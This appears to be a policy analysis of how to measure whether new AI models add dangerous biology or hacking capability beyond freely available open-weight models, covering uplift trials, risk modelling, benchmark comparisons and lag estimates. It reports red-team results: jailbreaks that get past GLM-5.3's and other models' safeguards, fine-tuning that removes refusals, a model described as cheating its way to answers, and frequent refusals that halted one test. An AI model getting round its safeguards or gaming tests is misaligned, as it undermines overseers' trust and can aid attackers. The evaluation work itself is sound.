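One of Anthropic's recent claims is hard to support with trials alone. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Because that claim is about availability, the evidence for it would have to include rivals' models. In April, Anthropic had described its trials as measuring uplift over the tools of 2023. A model could easily show uplift over that baseline while offering nothing that a competitor's model didn't.

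Trials can become more useful for judging availability as they age. The AI group in the laboratory trial used the best closed models of mid-2025. If open-weight models now match those models in biology, that group's results are a rough estimate of what novices can do with a model they can download for free. In the opening example, a measurement of the 10 would have become a measurement of the 9. Someone would first have to check that the open-weight models are comparable on these tasks, and novices may also have become better at using AI since the trial.

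### From uplift to expected damage

A trial result is not yet an estimate of harm. If a model lets 5% more novices complete a dangerous task, the danger still depends on how many people want to try, how often they try, and what happens when they succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a way to combine these numbers, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers come from SaferAI, a research organization. For each kind of attack, the researchers multiply four quantities:

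expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Some risk models for cyberattacks divide an attack into steps, using a standard public catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier steps worked. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 20% and 20%, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. Raising the first chance to 60% and the second to 25% would bring the total to 3%.

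The following numbers are invented:

| | No AI | Existing open-weight model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $1.00 million | $2.16 million | $2.48 million |

No single quantity rises by more than half between the first column and the last, but expected damage rises about two and a half times. An evaluator who looked at each quantity separately could easily conclude that the model did little.

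### Where the numbers come from

The researchers first estimate the no-AI column from reports on criminal activity, past cases and expert advice. They then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems of a given difficulty, taken from two existing tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each number, an expert gives a most likely value and a range around it.

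In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts went through this process for one of the nine kinds of attack. They made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers then used a computer to repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them. This produces a spread of possible damage figures, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would.

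Having nine experts do this for every kind of attack would have taken a lot of their time, so Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. The researchers found that current AI systems raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. More attackers, more attempts, better success rates and greater damage all contributed, but no single factor was the main cause in every case.

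The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a chance can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. The disagreement about the number of attackers makes the effect of availability harder to estimate, because making a capability easier to get is likely to change how many people use it.

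### How the estimates were checked

One outside expert reviewed each no-AI estimate, and one expert checked all the language models' estimates for implausible values. In the case where the researchers had answers from both language models and human experts, the two were close on the chances of success, but the language models often expected smaller increases in the other quantities and were more confident.

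These checks can catch careless mistakes, but they can't show that an estimate is right. Human experts and language models may agree because they have read the same reports. Comparing predictions with actual damage would be a better test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase. If yearly losses hardly change, the analysts know to look for an error. So far, though, there is little data on damage that can be traced to AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

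The estimates may still help show why people disagree. Two experts could both call a risk "significant" for different reasons. If their estimates show that one expects AI to double the number of attackers and the other expects it to double the attackers' success rate, they know what evidence to look for.

### How the baseline carries through

Murray and colleagues use a baseline with little or no AI, so their estimates correspond to the difference between the first and last columns of the table. In the invented case, that is $1.48 million a year. A developer who used the existing open-weight model as the baseline would report $0.32 million for the same new model. The second figure is much smaller because the existing model has already increased the number of attackers, how often they try and the chance that each attempt works.

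A no-AI baseline is also getting harder to estimate because criminals already use AI, so recent loss figures include some of its effect. Suppose an analyst found the middle column's $2.16 million in recent crime reports and treated it as the figure without AI. Multiplying it by the full increase of about two and a half times would give $5.3 million, more than twice the correct figure, because this would count the existing model's contribution twice. Older crime figures avoid this problem, but they don't reflect other changes since then, such as better defences.

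The method could be adapted to a post-AI baseline fairly easily. Since the experts tie their estimates to test scores, an analyst could calculate the damage for the best open-weight model's score and subtract it from the damage for the new model's score. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to access. A free download with no safeguards may attract many more attackers than a closed model whose developer shuts down suspicious accounts, and the analyst would have to estimate that difference separately.

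## Testing a new model against those already available

Developers usually compare a new model with its rivals by giving each model the same tasks, which is cheaper than adding another group of people to an uplift trial. The scores are the closest AI equivalent to the independent laboratory test that export officials accept as evidence of comparable quality.

A fair comparison requires the same tasks, tools and effort for every model. Effort includes how many attempts each model gets, how long it can work, and how hard the testers try to get past its refusals. If testers spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another, part of the difference in scores comes from the difference in testing effort.

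### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Until 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated the danger by checking how often a model refused harmful requests. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained gpt-oss further, before OpenAI published it, to show the worst it could do in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

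OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm gpt-oss would add beyond that of existing technology, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. Wallace and colleagues don't explain this further, but presumably they mean that monitoring and account bans can limit the harm from a closed model's dangerous abilities, whereas the risk from an open-weight model depends only on the abilities themselves. But the inability to recall a model is at least as good a reason to worry about total risk.

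The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity's research tool as a rough guide to what DeepSeek R1 could do with web browsing.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against existing open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
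| Written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than its competitors |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The troubleshooting result is the strongest evidence that gpt-oss added to what existing models could do. Biologists with PhDs wrote the questions from protocols they had used themselves and that weren't available online, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Even without the extra training, gpt-oss beat its competitors on this test. On most of the other tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

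SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was complete. So part of the baseline was already out of date when OpenAI published the study.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse biology questions. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how, lower on the other three internal tests, and about the same on SecureBio's. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a weaker model would be below it too. This argument concerns total risk, and it would hold even if no other company had released a model.

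The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training made little difference. In the simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the testers gave it hints. Because the comparison included no existing open-weight models, the study couldn't measure how much gpt-oss added to them in hacking, but this hardly mattered because gpt-oss was so weak at it.

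Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also cautioned that their results were noisy and that successive open releases could gradually increase risk.

### Training only one side

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the extra training, although an attacker could retrain DeepSeek R1 too. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and a rival without the extra training scores 56. If the same training would have raised the rival to 59, gpt-oss's real lead is one point instead of four. If it would have raised the rival to 63, gpt-oss adds nothing on that test.

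Wallace and colleagues probably didn't get the most out of gpt-oss either, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Both shortfalls affect the result:

measured lead = true lead + rival's untapped ability − new model's untapped ability.

The researchers worked hard to improve gpt-oss but did no extra training on its rivals, so the rivals probably had more untapped ability. If so, the study overstated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens its conclusion that the addition was small. That conclusion would be weaker if gpt-oss were unusually easy to improve, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare how easily people could retrain each model.

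The same omission makes the existing models look less dangerous than they were. Anyone using this study to estimate the total risk from open-weight models in August 2025 would get too low an answer.

A developer could also bias the comparison in its favour by testing its new model as released and removing refusals only from its rivals' models. On the written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the researchers had got around the other models' refusals. If they had tested only the released version of gpt-oss, it would have appeared to add nothing.

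### Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model called Inkling on July 15, 2026. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026).

The company tested whether Inkling had dangerous knowledge and could use it. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking. The company then retrained Inkling to find out its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It found Inkling's results in line with those of other open-weight models and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

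Thinking Machines did not think it was enough for Inkling to be no more capable than existing models. It also considered whether people could use harmful capabilities more easily because Inkling handles images and sound or is easy to customize. OpenAI's earlier study considered only test scores, which its researchers listed as a limitation.

Thinking Machines Lab published less evidence than OpenAI did. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling's general scores with those of rival models, and the comparison makes the conclusion plausible. For example, Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, compared with 82.7% for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. But the card has no scores for biology or hacking ability and doesn't define "material", so readers can't check the company's most important result.

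Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Inkling on all three image tests in the card, so people could already download a model at least as good with pictures. But the card has no audio scores for any other open-weight model, and audio is where Inkling is most unusual. A novice wearing laboratory gloves might well find it easier to talk to a model than to type, and the published scores don't show whether any existing open-weight model could already help in that way.

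### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but delayed releasing the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks for testing and strengthening safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments before Z.ai published the weights.

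Z.ai justified the release mainly by pointing to its benefits for defenders. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced tools should be available to developers of open-source software and small security teams, not just to a few companies with closed models. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once they had the weights.

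Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains the scores that caused the alarm. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack a system. ExploitGym also tests this, and its scores below are the share of 869 tasks solved within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3's gap to Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 |
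|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% | 80.0% | +0.7 points | 4.5 points |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 32.2% | −23.6 points | 22.2 points |
| ExploitGym | 15.0% | 28.4% | 8.1% | −13.5 points | 6.9 points |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 looks equal to the best closed models and only slightly better than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Someone who wanted to release GLM-5.3 could cite this result to argue that it added little to existing open-weight models, and someone at Anthropic could cite it to argue that Mythos 5 no longer needed restricting, because people could download its equal. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 is far ahead of Kimi K3 and far behind Mythos 5, which contradicts both arguments.

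As with export controls, the right comparison depends on the reason for the restriction. CyberGym is the more relevant test if officials are worried about attackers finding flaws, and ExploitBench is more relevant if they are worried about attackers breaking into systems, because a model that finds a flaw but can't exploit it is less useful for breaking in.

CyberGym is also too easy a test to distinguish these models. Even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, and eight models of very different ability fall within about 7 points. GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Mythos 5 is about 11 of 1,507 tasks. If both models had one attempt at each task, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +3 points.

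Sources differ on the name of the closed model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attribute the 83.8% to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's card labels that column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Both names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards can divert tasks to a weaker one. If they had diverted many tasks, the ExploitBench score should have been well below what the best American models achieve without safeguards. Those models averaged 76.2% in government tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the ExploitBench score of 78.0% is probably a fair measure of Mythos 5's ability, whichever name is right.

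The card gives detailed test settings for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and ExploitBench but none for the closed models, so readers can't tell whether those models had the same tools and time.

Even under the same time limit, two models may not do the same amount of work. On ExploitGym, Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens (short pieces of text) per second and Kimi K3 produces 40. GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours and Kimi K3 solved 70, but at those speeds GLM-5.3 can write almost three times as much in that time. In two hours, GLM-5.3 writes about as much as Kimi K3 does in six, and it solved 105 tasks. Its lead therefore shrinks from 60 tasks to 35 when the two models write similar amounts. The 60-task lead would matter to an attacker in a hurry, but the 35-task lead would be more relevant to one with plenty of time.

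### Tests by governments and outside researchers

Z.ai chose the tests and ran them on its own model, so independent results are useful. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, in line with Z.ai's figure.

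ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, so Kimi K3 could score about a third without completing any attacks. It didn't reach the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. An expert might be able to complete Kimi K3's partial attacks, but a beginner probably couldn't.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

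An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But one success in ten test attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might get the attacker noticed.

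CAISI (2026), the American institute, had earlier found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Z.ai reported a similar improvement on ExploitBench, from 24.4% to 54.4%.

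The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

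Irregular also found a problem with testing models on flaws inserted into open-source code. When it gave GLM-5.3 such a test, the model reproduced the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, which could help it notice what had changed. Closed models did this too. Memory would help much less with a flaw that had always been in the code, so these tests can exaggerate how well a model finds real flaws. A comparison between two models could still be fair if both remembered the code equally well, but a tester would have to check.

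### Testing the safeguards

Scores like these measure what a model can do, so the government institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests. People who used the public versions still faced those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Results from tests of safeguards can conflict as much as results from tests of ability. Thinking Machines' model card includes two tests of how safely models respond to harmful requests, where a higher score means safer responses.

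| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, closed | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, closed | 98.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | 98.0% | 65.2% |
| Inkling, open-weight | 98.6% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 98.5% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight | 98.6% | 36.0% |

All six models look equally safe on StrongREJECT but differ greatly on FORTRESS, where Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro does worse than two of the open-weight models. A company that wanted to claim that a rival's safeguards were weaker than its own, or just as strong, could probably find a test to support the claim.

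In its full report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models did. For an open-weight model, such a result applies mainly when someone uses the model through a hosting company.

Closed models can have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

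The same article describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Scoring each refusal as a failure would make Opus 4.7 look bad at hacking. That would be roughly right about the help an ordinary user could get, but quite wrong about the help available to someone who had found a way past the safeguards, so evaluators should report refusals separately from failed attempts.

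Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison could favor Claude, because Anthropic may already have trained it to resist well-known techniques. A better test would give independent attackers equal time to find a way past each model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's in June.

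Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has defended restricting its own most capable models, so it has an interest in showing that an unrestricted rival is dangerous. Its findings on GLM-5.3's safeguards are still believable, because SaferAI and the government institutes had found similar weaknesses in other Chinese open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues also compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. If the two models are comparable, Anthropic has lost much of its reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

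## How fast capabilities spread

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners on April 7, 2026. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building exploits. If they are right, the lag was a little under five months. Most researchers measure lag similarly, by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model with the closest score, and counting the months between the two release dates. A developer who argues that a capability will soon be available anyway is relying on an estimate of this lag.

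### Hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight usually require ten or more years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. AISI matched a second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The match is rough, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*,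 places DeepSeek's model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out more than three months before Opus 4.5.

The second kind of test was a long simulated attack, such as the 32-step attack on a company network that the British and American institutes later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its closest match was Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's upper figure describes only GLM-5.2. Using the better model's lag is reasonable for judging availability, because an attacker can choose that model.

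A long attack requires a model to keep track of what it has found and plan over many steps. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining the plan. AISI also had fewer of these tests, so it trusts their results less. The four-month lag on narrow tasks is probably more relevant for an experienced attacker who can do the planning, while the seven-month lag on long attacks is probably more relevant for a novice who needs the model to do everything.

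### General ability and biology

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch had estimated the lag at three months the previous October, so the general lag grew slightly, while AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking.

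Point gaps are hard to convert into months. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released the two more than eight months apart. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored nearly 152, while GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind if GPT-5 counts as its match, or about five if Gemini 3 Pro does. Its score is also uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

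CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), like AISI, found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but it found the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That makes the general lag six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's other estimates, including an October 2026 estimate for hacking.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
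| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

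No equally good figure exists for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it graded how readily and fully the model answered and didn't check whether the answers were right. The closest substitute is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which a retrained version of the model roughly matched o3 on some biology tests less than four months after o3 came out. But OpenAI made both models, so this is weak evidence of how quickly an independent developer would catch up. The furniture test may be the nearest thing to a measurement of models' ability to help a novice with photographs of a failed experiment.

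Estimates of lag go out of date too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Epoch's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025. A developer who used those figures in mid-2026 would have expected a longer head start than AISI's results suggest.

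### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the benchmark. On a public test of fixing software problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 (75% to 81%). On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind (42% to 78%). Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

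The measured lag also depends on how each model is tested. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the true lag may be a little shorter. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark.

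The length of the lag also depends on which dates are compared. GLM-5.3 became available for download nearly five months after the limited release of Mythos Preview, but less than three months after the public first got a model of that class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards. Counting from the end of Mythos Preview's training would give more than five months, though outsiders don't know the date. If American companies start holding finished models back for longer, the lag between public releases will shrink even if Chinese companies work no faster.

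Epoch's October estimate uses different dates again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking version of the index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They say this matches the best closed models of six to seven months ago, counting back from October. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting between release dates, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four to six months. Epoch's higher figure is therefore not evidence that the lag has grown since July.

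Counting the months between release dates shows how quickly open-weight developers caught up with a particular model. Counting the months up to today shows how old the best freely available capability is, and that number keeps growing until the next open release. Suppose that open-weight models come out in May and September, and each matches the best closed model from four months earlier. If closed models first reached a capability in February, the May release won't have it, because it only matches closed models from January. The capability becomes freely available in September, after seven months, although researchers would measure a lag of four months for both releases.

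### A model ahead of the trend

Some closed models also improve on their predecessors much more than others do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch found that these claims were based partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Neither was a good test of the version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

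Adding those seven months to the usual lag of four to seven gives a simple forecast that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, but GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026. It was still 5 points short of Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch's index, so Anthropic's researchers may have announced too early that comparable models had arrived. Even so, the forecast would have been a poor basis for planning. AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

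### How long an availability finding lasts

A finding that an open-weight model makes a capability widely available is more likely to have been made too early, or to cover less than people assume, than to become outdated because the supply ends. That rarely happens with open-weight models, though it can happen when the supply comes from a foreign factory.

According to Epoch AI, a startup called AISLE responded to Mythos Preview by claiming that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate it. That is fairly good evidence that some skill at finding flaws was already available. The same claim would have been wrong about building exploits, because Mythos Preview was far better at that than earlier models. Five months later, when GLM-5.3 was free to download, the claim was roughly true of building exploits too.

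If Anthropic had believed that claim in April and released Mythos Preview without restrictions, attackers would have had the model for five months by September, when the claim might have seemed correct. As in the earlier calculation about releasing a capability four months early, a claim that comes true later justifies only the risk from that point on.

A finding that a capability is already widely available also applies only up to a certain level of ability. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, help at the level of Opus 4.6 became available to anyone who could run it. That didn't justify releasing Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on CAISI's run of ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. By October, GLM-5.3 had reached 160 on Epoch's hacking index, but two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. A finding based on an open-weight model tends to become more secure as more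 people download the model, but it covers less and less of what the newest closed models can do.

People who download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which at one byte each need 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. GLM-5.3 was better at building exploits, with about a ninth as many parameters. An assessor who had decided in July that few attackers could run the best open-weight model would have had to reconsider within weeks.

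### What it costs to use an open-weight model

One export-law criterion is whether a capability is available in sufficient quantity. This criterion matters most once anyone can copy the weights, and whether it is met depends largely on cost. AISI estimated the cost of one 100-million-token run of its long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One run | Runs for $1,000 |
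|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, closed | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight | $1.19 | 840 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's price is a little misleading because it was the weakest of these models at the attack. An attacker cares about the cost per success, which is the cost of a run divided by the chance that it works. DeepSeek's runs cost about a seventieth as much as Claude's, so if failures had no other downside, it could succeed a seventieth as often and still match Claude's cost per success. But if a model can never get past a certain step, even 840 attempts will all fail.

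AISI also made a fairer cost comparison, using only narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These prices are only a guide, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

Serious attacks are also becoming cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes before they reach users, and GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the flaws. It built working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen saved passwords from someone who only loaded a malicious page. In April only Anthropic's partners had access to a model with comparable exploit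 skills, but by the autumn a small criminal group could afford one.

Dangerous capabilities may spread to home computers next. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI models within a year of their release. If the same holds for hacking, people could be running a model like Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027. They would no longer have to pay to rent computers, and no hosting company could see what they were doing.

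### What five months bought

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview until an open-weight model had roughly caught up with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic releases Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing | Selected defenders |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public with strong safeguards, trusted partners with fewer |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's security partners |
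| End of August | Z.ai publishes the weights | Anyone with enough computing power |

The partners benefited most directly. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Public records fit this account. Epoch found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

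Mythos Preview's capabilities were not the only reason partners found these flaws. Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million worth of use, and Epoch points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. The benefit of the delay was the extra flaws defenders found compared with using older models, plus any harm it prevented attackers from doing with Mythos Preview in those five months, but nobody has measured either.

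Ordinary users of the repaired software benefited without knowing it. Small security teams outside the program benefited much less. They could use Fable 5 from June, though its safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate work, and they didn't get an unrestricted model of this kind until attackers did.

Finding a flaw also helps only if someone repairs it and users install the repair. The Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can even help attackers until users install it. The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag fell from eight months for 2025 to five and a half for 2026. If a repair takes three months from discovery to installation, defenders can finish repairing before the lag ends everything they find in the first five months of the longer lag, but only what they find in the first two and a half months of the shorter one. A reduction of less than a third in the lag would then have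 halved the useful part of the head start.

### Whether a few months matter

Restricting the best models can still help when the lag is short, though some people conclude that it is futile. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, makes the related argument that GLM-5.2 could change criminals' business more than a stronger model they can't get, because they can run it privately and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack. Saxe may well be right about where the immediate danger is. But if unmonitored access to GLM-5.2 helps criminals that much, unmonitored access to Mythos Preview would probably have helped them more, which is a reason to keep the restriction.

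The delay can also recur, which the argument from futility leaves out. As long as closed models keep improving and their developers keep giving defenders early access, defenders get a new head start with each model, and attackers who rely on downloaded models are always using capabilities that are several months old.

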